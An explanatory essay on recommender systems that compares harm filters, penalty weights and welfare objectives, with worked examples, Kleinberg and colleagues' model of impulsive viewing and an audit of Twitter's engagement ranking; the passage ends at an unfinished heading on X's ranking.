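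It also matters whether the limit applies to each item or to the list as a whole. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected share of unwanted items in a list, at a level the user chooses. In the teenager's example, the original three videos have an average risk of (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.47. A limit of 0.5 on the average would let the extreme-dieting video through, because the recipe lowers the average. *ACT* (2025) describes a still broader kind of limit, used at YouTube, where the system maximises a main objective while "guardrails" keep other measures, such as responsibility, within set bounds. Limits on averages make sense for minor annoyances, but one very harmful video can do damage even if the rest of the list is harmless.

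*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* tests a filter that removes activities with poor expected welfare and ranks the rest by engagement. A strict filter may leave nothing to show, but the system can often fall back on a more cautious suggestion, such as an activity closer to home. It abstains only if no option of the right kind passes the filter.

### Recent filters

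De Toni and colleagues tackle the choice of cut-off. Their filter drops items that score too low, where the score might be the predicted chance that the user won't flag the item as unwanted. To set the cut-off, they try it on data from n users whom the filter has not yet served and work out R, the average share of flagged items in those users' lists. They accept the cut-off if:

[n / (n + 1)] × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

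α is the limit the user has chosen. The extra 1 / (n + 1) is a safety margin for the case where the next user flags everything. With 99 users and a limit of 5%, R has to be about 4% or less. The method then guarantees that the limit holds on average, though not for each person, as long as future users resemble those in the data.

In tests on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, the method kept to the limits. Removing items often left the list of recommendations too short, so the method filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged. This worked only when it excluded videos the user had skipped the first time, because people sometimes flag a video on its second appearance.

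However, the method protects people only from what they flag. Even among Kuaishou users who had flagged something, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) likewise measures harm by unwanted exposure to sensitive content. The teenager in the example wants the dieting videos and may never flag one.

Other designers try to estimate the risk to a particular person. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that recommend films and games in conversation. In the paper's example, someone looking for a film in which a woman fights monsters says it is for an eight-year-old and mentions a phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but contains firearms, so *Coraline* would be a better choice.

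Their system infers such a sensitivity from the conversation and scores each film against it. It starts from a parents' guide that rates films from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) for violence, frightening scenes and three other kinds of content:

Risk = Σ (weight × severity) / (3 × Σ weight)

Suppose a sensitivity gives violence a weight of 2 and frightening scenes a weight of 1. A film with severe violence (3) and moderately frightening scenes (2) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 9, or 0.89. With only mild violence (1), it would score 0.44. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 0.66 or more as unsafe. Specific triggers, such as the death of an animal, raise the score to 1 regardless of the other ratings. Hao and colleagues first trained models on lists with the unsafe films removed. They then rewarded the models for relevant suggestions and penalised them for unsafe ones, most heavily for those near the top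 of the list.

By this measure, 35% of the first five films that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggested were unsafe for the user, compared with 1.2% for one of the trained models. That trained model's first ten suggestions included 11% of the films that people had recommended in the original conversations, compared with 14% for GPT-5.2. Human raters also found very few unsafe films in the lists of two other trained models.

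A threshold can have a large effect that goes unnoticed, as in the scoring for games. A game that contains something the user wants to avoid gets a risk of 0.6 if it is rated for teenagers and 0.8 if it is rated for those over 17. Since the threshold is again 0.66, a teen-rated game always passes, even if it contains exactly what the user wants to avoid.

*SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) defines safety as a relation between a person and an item. A video about hospitals may comfort a former nurse with dementia but distress a child recovering from surgery, so it can't be labelled safe or unsafe without knowing who will watch it. The system uses a language model to read a user's profile and request, and asks a carer for permission if the subject is risky. It retrieves three to five videos and writes a few questions about them, such as whether a film about cars has screeching tyres.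 Software that analyses pictures and sound then answers the questions for the first five minutes of a video, with timestamps. The language model accepts or rejects the video, and the user sees the first one that passes.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on 90 requests from 30 invented dementia patients. The filter's choices differed from YouTube's ranking in 80% to 93% of cases, which shows that it changes what people see but not that it makes them safer. A distressing scene in the sixth minute would also get through. The system needs to know a lot about a patient's health and fears, so the privacy problem that Milano and colleagues identified in filter settings is greater here.

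*Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users set the filtering rules themselves. A user describes in ordinary words what bothers them, and a language model turns this into a rule that the user can edit. Another model determines whether the words and pictures in a post give factual grounds for applying the rule. Users who think a post was wrongly blocked can appeal, and the system may then suggest an exception, such as one for satire. The aim is to avoid blocking too much, since someone who dislikes anxious marketing about new technology may still want to read an explanation of how the technology works. On 473 deliberately confusing posts, the system made 74% fewer wrong blocks than a filter that read only text. In a week-long trial, 19 people reported favourably on the control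 it gave them.

Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, prefer moving harmful items down the list to removing them. A language model compares the items in pairs, picks the more harmful one in each pair, if there is one, and moves the worst to the end. They argue that this preserves freedom of expression and a range of viewpoints, while most people will pay less attention to items further down. In lists of 20 items, half of them harmful, harmless items filled about 86% of the first five places with their best method, against 79% with OpenAI's moderation tool. However, all ten harmful items stayed on the list, where users could still reach them by scrolling.

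### Recommending and making available

Defenders of filtering need to explain why a company may host a video that it shouldn't recommend. Their best explanation is that hosting and recommending are different acts. A library that keeps a book about suicide methods on its shelves lets readers find it. A librarian who picks out the book, unasked, for a reader she knows to be depressed has chosen it for that reader, and what she knew should have stopped her. A company that recommends a video also selects it for a particular person, often using what it has inferred about them.

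If not recommending an item is different from removing it, a filter can be stricter than a moderation rule. An adult who wants an extreme-dieting video can still search for it and loses little. But the distinction matters less on an app where people rarely search and mostly watch whatever comes next, because not recommending a video there comes close to hiding it.

The argument also depends on how one thinks about risk. In the example, the chance that the teenager watches the dieting video and comes to harm is 0.63, so the chance that no harm occurs is more than one in three. Milano and colleagues hold that exposing someone to a risk can itself be a wrong. If so, a lucky outcome would not excuse the recommendation. This matters in practice because a company rarely learns what happened to a viewer, but it can fairly be judged on what it knew when it made the recommendation.

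However, imposing a risk cannot always be wrong. Milano and colleagues note that most activities impose risks on somebody, and even a football video may inspire someone to play and break a leg. Whether a risk is acceptable seems to depend on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the person stands to gain and whether they have knowingly accepted it. A threshold on estimated harm covers only likelihood and seriousness. An adult who asks for a harrowing war documentary may have good reasons to watch it, and a filter based only on the risk score does not account for them.

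### Does a recommendation only report a prediction?

A defender of accuracy may reply that "Recommended for you" only means that people with similar histories tended to watch the item, and that nobody does wrong by reporting a true statistic.

A recommender also selects which items to show. If it only reported predictions, it would print the chance of a watch beside every title and could list the titles alphabetically. The five predictions for the teenager are equally accurate wherever the videos appear, and the company still has to decide which three to show. Milano and colleagues write, "Any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values." It can be wrong to share even an accurate prediction, as when a friend tells a recovering alcoholic which new whisky he would love. Tang and Winoto already accept in their title that the user will like the item, so more evidence that the prediction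 is correct doesn't answer their argument.

The reply is right that a recommendation need not be an endorsement. Users who know that a list reflects their past behaviour are less likely to mistake a dieting video for advice. The case for filtering is therefore stronger if it rests on the fact that the company selects the items, not on a claim that it endorses them.

### Utility or rights?

How strict a filter should be depends partly on what kind of wrong it prevents. Milano and colleagues ask whether a recommender lowers someone's utility, roughly by leaving them worse off, or violates their rights. They also ask whether it does so at once or exposes the person to a future risk. Some of the problems they discuss fall into place like this:

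| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inappropriate content | Recommendations that users can't understand |
| Rights | Unfair recommendations, interference with autonomy | Breaches of privacy |

Classifying inappropriate content as only a matter of utility is awkward for defenders of filtering, because it makes a hard filter look too rigid. A loss of utility can be weighed against a gain, so if a film disturbs someone a little and delights them a great deal, the balance favours recommending it. A hard filter would block the film however much the person was predicted to like it. In this respect it works like a right, which normally limits what others may do to a person whatever the gain.

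The classification isn't firm, though. When discussing the early filters, Milano and colleagues treat recommendations that conflict with a user's values as a matter of rights. They also give exposure to damaging content as an example of a risk that can wrong someone. It seems reasonable to say that people have a right not to have a company impose grave dangers on them, such as encouragement to self-harm, but it is harder to argue that they have a right not to see a mildly upsetting film.

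For lesser harms, a filter makes more sense as a rule of thumb. The system can estimate harm only roughly, and it predicts whether a user will watch a video, which may have little to do with how much good the video does. If the system weighed these two estimates against each other, it could treat a strong compulsion to watch as a benefit. A fixed limit on harm prevents this. But this argument holds only while the measurements are poor. If a system could estimate how much good and harm each item would do to a user, the designer could aim directly at the user's welfare and would have little reason to maximise watching within a limit.

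## The case for user welfare as the objective

After a filter removes some content, the designer still has to decide how the recommender should choose among the rest. People who want user welfare as the objective think this decision matters at least as much as deciding what to filter out.

The main argument comes from a 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues, who suspect that nobody can design a system to keep out harmful content without some account of what is good. A rule against false stories doesn't help a news site decide which of its true stories to recommend. Anyone who thinks social media should stop ranking by engagement also has to name something else to rank by, because the software has to maximise some quantity.

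A designer who filters out harmful items and ranks the rest by predicted watching has still chosen something to maximise, and with it a definition of what is good. That choice needs a reason. In the earlier example, with a filter threshold of 0.5, the teenager saw the fitness challenge first, ahead of a safer recipe and a harmless comedy, because the model gave it the highest chance of a watch. This doesn't prove that filters fail, and ranking the remaining items this way may work well enough.

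Stray and colleagues write about "values" rather than "harms" because looking only for harms ignores most of a set of principles widely used in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. People have questioned this choice, since a recommender that contributes to depression seems more urgent than one that could make people a little happier. Stray and colleagues grant that the two framings sometimes differ only in wording. One advantage of focusing on harms is that outsiders can more easily hold a company to a promise not to promote eating disorders than to a promise to serve human values.

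### From "eudaemonic" systems to human-centred design

Rodriguez and Watkins (2009), two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, presented an early and very ambitious version of the idea in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*. They proposed that recommenders should evolve into "eudaemonic" systems, from the Greek word for happiness or flourishing. They reasoned that people's jobs, friends and books shape their characters, so recommenders that influence these choices already influence moral development, whether or not anyone designed them to.

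Rodriguez and Watkins thought existing recommenders had too little data about people to serve their well-being. A site that only has data on films, for example, cannot suggest the right novel for the beach. They proposed, but did not build or test, a eudaemonic system that would combine data on every part of a person's life, including how their well-being changed with what they did. They hoped to get much of this data from the Web of Data, a network of linked public databases that then held 89 data sets and about 4.5 billion relationships. In the most ambitious version, the system would detect early signs of discontent and meet a need before the person felt it.

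Later writers kept the goal but started from the recommenders that companies already had. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon complained that the most popular recommenders maximise what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues looked at how companies had tried to do better. They found that designers commonly notice a problem such as clickbait, find a way to measure it, and adjust the recommender to show less of it.

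The paper mainly criticizes companies for working this way only after a problem has spread, and on one problem at a time. A fix can also cause a new problem. Ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive. And designers tend to fix what they and their friends notice, so their own moral views count for more than other people's. The paper recommends involving users from the start. It describes a food-donation service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own views. The models then voted on how to match donations with recipients, and the people who ran the project reported that the results were fairer.

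By 2025 the idea had its own academic workshop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* that the first workshop, held in Sydney that year, accepted 6 of 14 papers and drew about 40 people in person and more than 60 online. In their call for a second, planned for 2026, they ask researchers to move from optimising engagement towards systems that understand, involve and benefit people. The call also covers privacy, fairness and security, so it is more a broad programme than a proposal for one objective.

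### How to build a welfare objective

Software can't maximise welfare until someone turns it into numbers. The simplest way is to survey some users, for example with Facebook's question about whether a post was worth their time, and use a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Stray and colleagues report that this is common in industry, though companies have said little about it. They warn that predicted answers are only a stand-in for real ones, so companies have to keep surveying people and comparing the two.

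Designers can also use human labels. Companies first tried to detect clickbait from simple signs, such as how soon a reader came back after clicking, but these missed a lot of it. Facebook and others then paid people to label examples as clickbait or not, and used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items in the same way. Stray and colleagues describe similar classifiers for "toxic" comments and healthy conversation. Designers can use a classifier's output as a goal in training, as a test that every change to the software must pass, or as a term in the ranking score.

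A third approach is to reward the system for what happens to users over months. Most recommenders predict only how users will respond to the next few items. Reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions lead to the best results, can in principle plan further ahead. This suits the teenager's case, where one diet video may do little harm but a daily stream of them may do a lot. Stray and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which reinforcement learning reduced the share of unhealthy items, both on average and for the users who saw the most. But users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in recommendations, and Stray and colleagues call long-term well-being a major open problem.

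There is little evidence so far that designing recommenders for user welfare makes people's lives better. Researchers at Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, found that a health app improved well-being when it matched activities to users' personalities, for example by suggesting social events to extroverts. Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a proxy for well-being, but by 2021 nobody had published the effects on users. Adding a welfare feature without changing the objective can backfire. A sleep reminder on a short-video platform increased late-night use, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026).

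### What a weight does that a filter doesn't

Whatever numbers a designer collects, the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. A simple version for the teenager's feed is:

Score = predicted chance of watching − w × risk of harm

The weight w sets how much watching the designer would give up to avoid a given amount of risk. The table shows the scores at two values of w.

| Video | Chance of watching | Risk | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.5 |
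|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Fitness challenge | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Recipe | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Comedy | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Football | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a weight of 0.1, the order is the same as with no protection, and the extreme-dieting video stays first. It loses first place once the weight passes 0.2, drops out of the top three at about 0.31, and is last at 0.5, where the recipe comes first. A company could therefore truthfully say that its ranking takes harm into account even if the feed hasn't changed. Outsiders would need to know the weight to judge the claim.

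Unlike a filter, a weight allows trade-offs. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter treats the fitness challenge's risk of 0.4 as if it were zero, and the video goes to the top. With a weight of 0.5, the video stays on the screen but drops to third, which seems a better response to a moderate risk. For grave risks the trade-off is a weakness because, as with demotion, a strong enough appeal outweighs the penalty. A designer can combine the two methods by filtering out the worst items and weighting the rest.

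The formula also has a flaw that a true welfare objective would avoid. It counts watching as a benefit and subtracts harm separately, although a video harms the teenager only if she watches it. A better estimate of a video's effect on her would be:

Expected welfare = chance of watching × (good done if watched − harm done if watched)

Suppose any watched video does 1 unit of good, and harm, if it happens, subtracts 2 units. The dieting video then scores 0.70 × (1 − 2 × 0.9), or −0.56, and the comedy comes first with 0.42. If the chance of watching the dieting video rises to 0.95, its score falls to −0.76. A harmful video therefore ranks lower when the user is more likely to watch it. But the designer now has to estimate how much good each video does, and giving them all a 1 is only a guess.

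### What would count as welfare?

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three standard types, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit. A recommender would need to measure something different under each type.

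| Theory | What makes a life go well | What a recommender could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | Mood during and after use |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Whether users wanted to spend their time this way |
| Objective list | Having certain good things, such as friendship or knowledge | Changes in friendships, health or learning |

Hedonism seems the easiest theory of welfare to build into a recommender, since an app can ask people how they feel. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. In a well-known objection, you choose between eighty years of a full human life and the life of an oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as you like. If only the total pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is better, which many people find absurd. A feed that supplied mild amusement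 for hours every day would also do well on Bentham's measure, and its critics would object in much the same way.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes two philosophers who call this the dominant view among economists and philosophers. The view supports ranking by clicks less than it first seems to. *AI Wellbeing* also cites the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who holds that only genuine attraction counts, not a mere tendency to behave in some way. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks mostly reflect fast reactions rather than considered wants. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have under ideal conditions, which a platform could hardly observe.

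On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the difficulties of what goes on the list, who decides, and whether anyone may override people's preferences when they don't match it. Psychologists do have usable lists, such as Martin Seligman's, which has five parts: positive emotion, engagement (meaning absorption, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, recommends a questionnaire based on these five, along with a scale of life satisfaction, and suggests asking people again days or weeks later. A recommender could use the same method.

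The theories can imply different rankings for the same video. A frank account of recovery from an eating disorder might upset the teenager, so a system that tracked mood would rank it low. She may also not want to see it, so a system that tracked her desires might rank it low too. But a system that aimed at health might put it first. Some philosophers think that one theory fits adults and another fits children. If they are right, a platform would need to know a user's age before choosing what to measure.

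Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, present the choice of objective as a fictional meeting at a technology company. A libertarian wants to maximise use, with corrections based on occasionally asking people whether they are doing what they most want to do. A user researcher wants people to review their activity and rate how well it fits their ideal selves, so that the system can minimise regret. An ethicist objects that people might have regretted the alternative even more. She would have the system learn from similar but more experienced users, or from an expert account of the good life that each user chooses. The libertarian answers that sometimes people just want to indulge. Nobody wins the argument, and each proposal has a real weakness.

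### Welfare in multi-stakeholder systems

Some designers want a recommender to serve several groups at once. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, name four: users, the providers of the items, the company that runs the system, and society. They find that these designs rest on neoclassical welfare economics, which usually defines welfare as satisfying preferences and infers preferences from choices. Maximising welfare in this sense may therefore mean little more than giving people what they choose, which is close to the accuracy position.

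These designs also need a way to add the groups' interests together:

Total welfare = Σ (weight of group × benefit to group)

Suppose one ranking gives users a benefit of 0.6 and advertisers 0.2, while another gives each group 0.5. With equal weights, the second has the higher total, 1.0 compared with 0.8, although users are worse off. So a system can maximise total welfare without maximising the user's. Milano and colleagues admit that the groups' benefits are hard to compare because they have no common unit. They reply that recommenders built only for users make the same trade-offs less openly. For example, a shop that promotes obscure products to clear its catalogue serves its own interest through what looks like advice to the customer.

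The objections to equating welfare with satisfied preferences are harder to answer. People's preferences may be "dirty": incoherent, badly informed or mistaken. Someone who keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit may also care about their health, and recommending more snacks may make them worse off. Economists have proposed working out what people would prefer if they had the facts right, but that requires comparing a person's choices under different conditions, which is difficult, especially with a huge catalogue. A recommender can also shape a preference and then satisfy it, which would count as a success under the theory. And a whole family may share an account, so the preferences the system satisfies may not be any one person's.

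Milano and colleagues respond that every recommender has these problems and nobody can remove them, so companies should monitor the preferences their systems pick up and explain recommendations to users. This advice is sensible, but explaining a recommendation doesn't show whether satisfying a preference the system created benefits anyone.

### When should a recommender hold back?

If a recommender system aims to leave people better off, its best choice may sometimes be to recommend nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Uğurel and Yabe turn this idea into two conditions for suggesting an outing. They define an outing's net benefit as the enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there.

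The first condition concerns whether the outing is likely to be worth it at all:

Chance that (enjoyment − travel cost) ≥ 0 must be at least α

Suppose the system estimates a restaurant's enjoyment at 0.6 and the travel cost at 0.4. After feedback on one trip, these estimates are so uncertain that the chance of a benefit is only about 58%. After four trips, the chance is about 66%, even if the estimates haven't changed. With α at 0.6, the system would hold back after one trip and recommend the restaurant after four, so it is more cautious with users it has little data on.

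The second condition compares the outing with the best alternative:

Expected (benefit of the best available outing − benefit of this one) must be at most ε

A good restaurant across town could pass the first test but fail this one if the user would have been happier at a café nearby.

Uğurel and Yabe argue that an intermediate level of strictness is best, because a lax rule lets bad suggestions through and a very strict one withholds good ones too. They tested this by simulating 250 people in a city over 60 days and comparing each person's outing with the one they would have taken without a recommender.

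| Rule | Left worse off | Left better off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Chance of benefit at least 0.3 | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Chance of benefit at least 0.6 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Limit on expected regret | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The share left worse off fell by about a fifth, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as roughly 30%. Even a recommender that knew everyone's preferences perfectly left more than a quarter of them worse off, partly because it didn't allow for traffic. So a system that aims at welfare will still hurt some people, and one with ordinary data will hurt more. Real travellers may behave differently from simulated ones. The conditions should apply to other services, but the downsides of watching a video, such as lost sleep, are harder to estimate than those of a drive.

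### Disagreement, gaming and overreach

The most obvious objection is that there is little consensus on how to define well-being. Stray and colleagues accept this, but reply that no method of choosing is free of values, since someone always has to decide which outcomes to compare and whose preferences count. In their 2021 paper, they add that many values are widely shared and that governments already use measures of well-being in public policy.

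This reply works against anyone who thinks ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't tell a designer which account to choose. The ethicist in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues suggests starting with conditions that make almost everyone miserable, such as loneliness. A system could try to reduce those for all its users and let each user choose what to aim for beyond that. People do seem to agree more about what makes a life bad than about what makes it ideal. But this concedes something to the defenders of filters, because people agree most about the harms those defenders already want to prevent.

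A second worry is that any measure of welfare will stop working once a system tries to maximise it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Schools judged by test scores, for instance, start teaching to the test. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that software always maximises a number that represents an abstract goal, so the number and the goal can diverge. A platform that maximised "worth your time" answers might end up showing posts that people feel they ought to approve of, since people tend to give answers that make them look good. Creators would also learn what earns a high score.

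Goodhart's law applies to engagement too, so it is no reason to prefer engagement to welfare. Designers can use several measures, talk to users at length, and check whether the numbers still match what people report about their lives. It would also help to keep one good measure out of the objective, so that optimizing doesn't distort it. The law is still a fair objection when a company claims to have improved its users' welfare but has only improved a survey score.

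The last objection is that a system aimed at people's welfare could end up running their lives. Rodriguez and Watkins come close to welcoming this. They imagine people choosing a job, a partner and a restaurant by computation instead of on the advice of family and friends, and accepting on faith that the algorithm's choices are best. They conclude that "the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path". Such a system would also need an alarming amount of personal data.

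Few later supporters want a system to take over people's choices like this. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a service could show people a summary of their past month's use and ask how well it matched their goals, which leaves the goals to the user. The 2022 paper includes control and agency among the values a recommender should serve. If running one's own life is part of living well, a system that made those choices for people would fail by its own standard. Rodriguez and Watkins partly accept this, since they describe a flourishing life as one in which people actively meet their own needs, which is hard to do if software meets those needs for them. This argument matters only if the designer gives autonomy enough weight, and a system that measured only mood or health would give it none.

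## Do clicks show what is good for the user?

Defenders of accuracy can argue that if people click on what benefits them, a system that predicts clicks well and ranks by them already serves their welfare, so no separate measure is needed. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and a want that people report when asked a stated preference. The argument works only if revealed preferences are a good guide to what leaves people better off.

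In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party to question whether clicks show what is good for the user. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. A host who looks only at how much people eat will treat the chips and the salad the same way.

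Kleinberg and colleagues set aside the common explanation that apps are unsatisfying because advertising rewards companies for holding users' attention. They ask whether a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy would succeed if it could observe only what users do. They also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier.

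### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self and looks at one item after another. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. After each item, the reflective self still wants another with probability q. Each wanted item is worth v on average. Spending the time on something else, the outside option, is worth 1 per item.

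A session then has two parts. In the first, the user still wants to be there. The first item is wanted for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on, which gives an expected number of

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

Each of these items gives the user v and costs 1 in lost time, a net gain of v − 1.

In the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The expected number of extra items is

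p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

These items are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost 1 each. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Expected net utility = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

The reflective self can anticipate this. It decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected net utility is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so a session without impulsive viewing is worth 5. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

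| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | none | none | 0 (never visits) | 0 |

A well-meaning platform that tests different kinds of content will remove everything users gained from visiting, yet conclude that they are happier because sessions grew from 10 items to 15. If it goes slightly further, they quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions is worth nothing to the user. They suggest that this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

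The result weakens Netflix's argument that members keep judging the service and will cancel if it serves them badly. Users in the model judge the service correctly, but they leave only when a visit has negative value, so they can lose all five units of benefit before any of them leaves.

### When more engagement does mean more welfare

If the impulsive self plays no part, longer sessions usually mean the user is better off. For the same user with p at 0, better content might raise v from 1.5 to 1.52 and q from 0.9 to 0.92. The expected session would then grow from 10 items to 12.5, and its worth would rise from 5 to 6.5. But the platform could also get sessions of 12.5 items by raising p to about 0.71 without changing the content's quality, and then a session would be worth only 2.5. Session length alone therefore can't show which change the platform has made.

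Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement does nearly as well as possible for users if no content is very moreish (hard to stop consuming) and all of it is about equally valuable. In that case, sessions get longer mainly because people want more items. A catalogue of recipes or lectures might come close to meeting these conditions. The researchers don't assume that all online content is moreish.

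Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since an item that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, and q stays at 0.9. The user then does best when p is about 0.68, where a session lasts about 12 items and is worth about 9.7, nearly twice as much as with no moreishness. Beyond that point, sessions get longer but lose value, and at about 24 items they are worth nothing. In this example, the platform serves the user by increasing engagement only until sessions reach about 12 items.

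Engagement can also be a poor guide to what is good for users when they are not acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need only one short video, but a series of ten long ones will keep them watching for longer. In the model, padding content in this way raises q and lowers v. With p at 0, v at 1.2 and q at 0.95, the session doubles from 10 items to 20, but its value to the user falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than other content on offer, it is either more moreish or padded.

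The model is theoretical, so it shows how clicks and welfare could diverge but not how often they do. It also simplifies by assuming that users don't change over time, that items don't get better or worse during a session, and that people know roughly what a visit will be worth to them.

### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the premise on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, without displaying them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

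Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order, so they were not judging one feed against the other. For each tweet, they said whether it was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If a feed were angry only because the user followed angry accounts, the chronological feed would be just as angry.

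The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically varied. A figure of 0.47 means the ranked feed's average was higher by about half that amount.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
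| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company that tests whether users return would favour pleasant feelings. The feed made people slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' tone and political leaning, and its judgments showed effects in the same direction as the readers' did.

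The most relevant result is how participants rated the tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so their behaviour suggests they prefer it. When asked, participants preferred its tweets only very slightly to the most recent ones, and they liked its political tweets less than the most recent political tweets. This slight overall preference means engagement evidently contains some information about what people want. But a system that predicted ten kinds of engagement did barely better than date order, which doesn't try to guess anyone's tastes.

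The audit compares two kinds of preference and does not measure welfare directly. Someone may be glad to have read a tweet that made them angry, especially if it was about a real injustice. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets may also have tired them. Milli and colleagues studied each person at only one moment, and they point out that experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

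### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. For each user, they then took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty that the user had rated, breaking ties at random.

This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. But when readers chose political tweets one by one, they seem to have chosen for agreement more than for civility. Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by their political opponents and tweets that attacked their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common.

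So what people say they want is not necessarily better for civic life than what they click on. Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. People's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than their preference for their own racial or religious group.

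The small pool of tweets may partly explain the drawback. Twitter had chosen about half of the twenty tweets because it expected users to engage with them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to opponents, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side. This tie-break adds a value the users had not asked for, but it decides only between tweets they rated equally.

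### How X's ranking has changed

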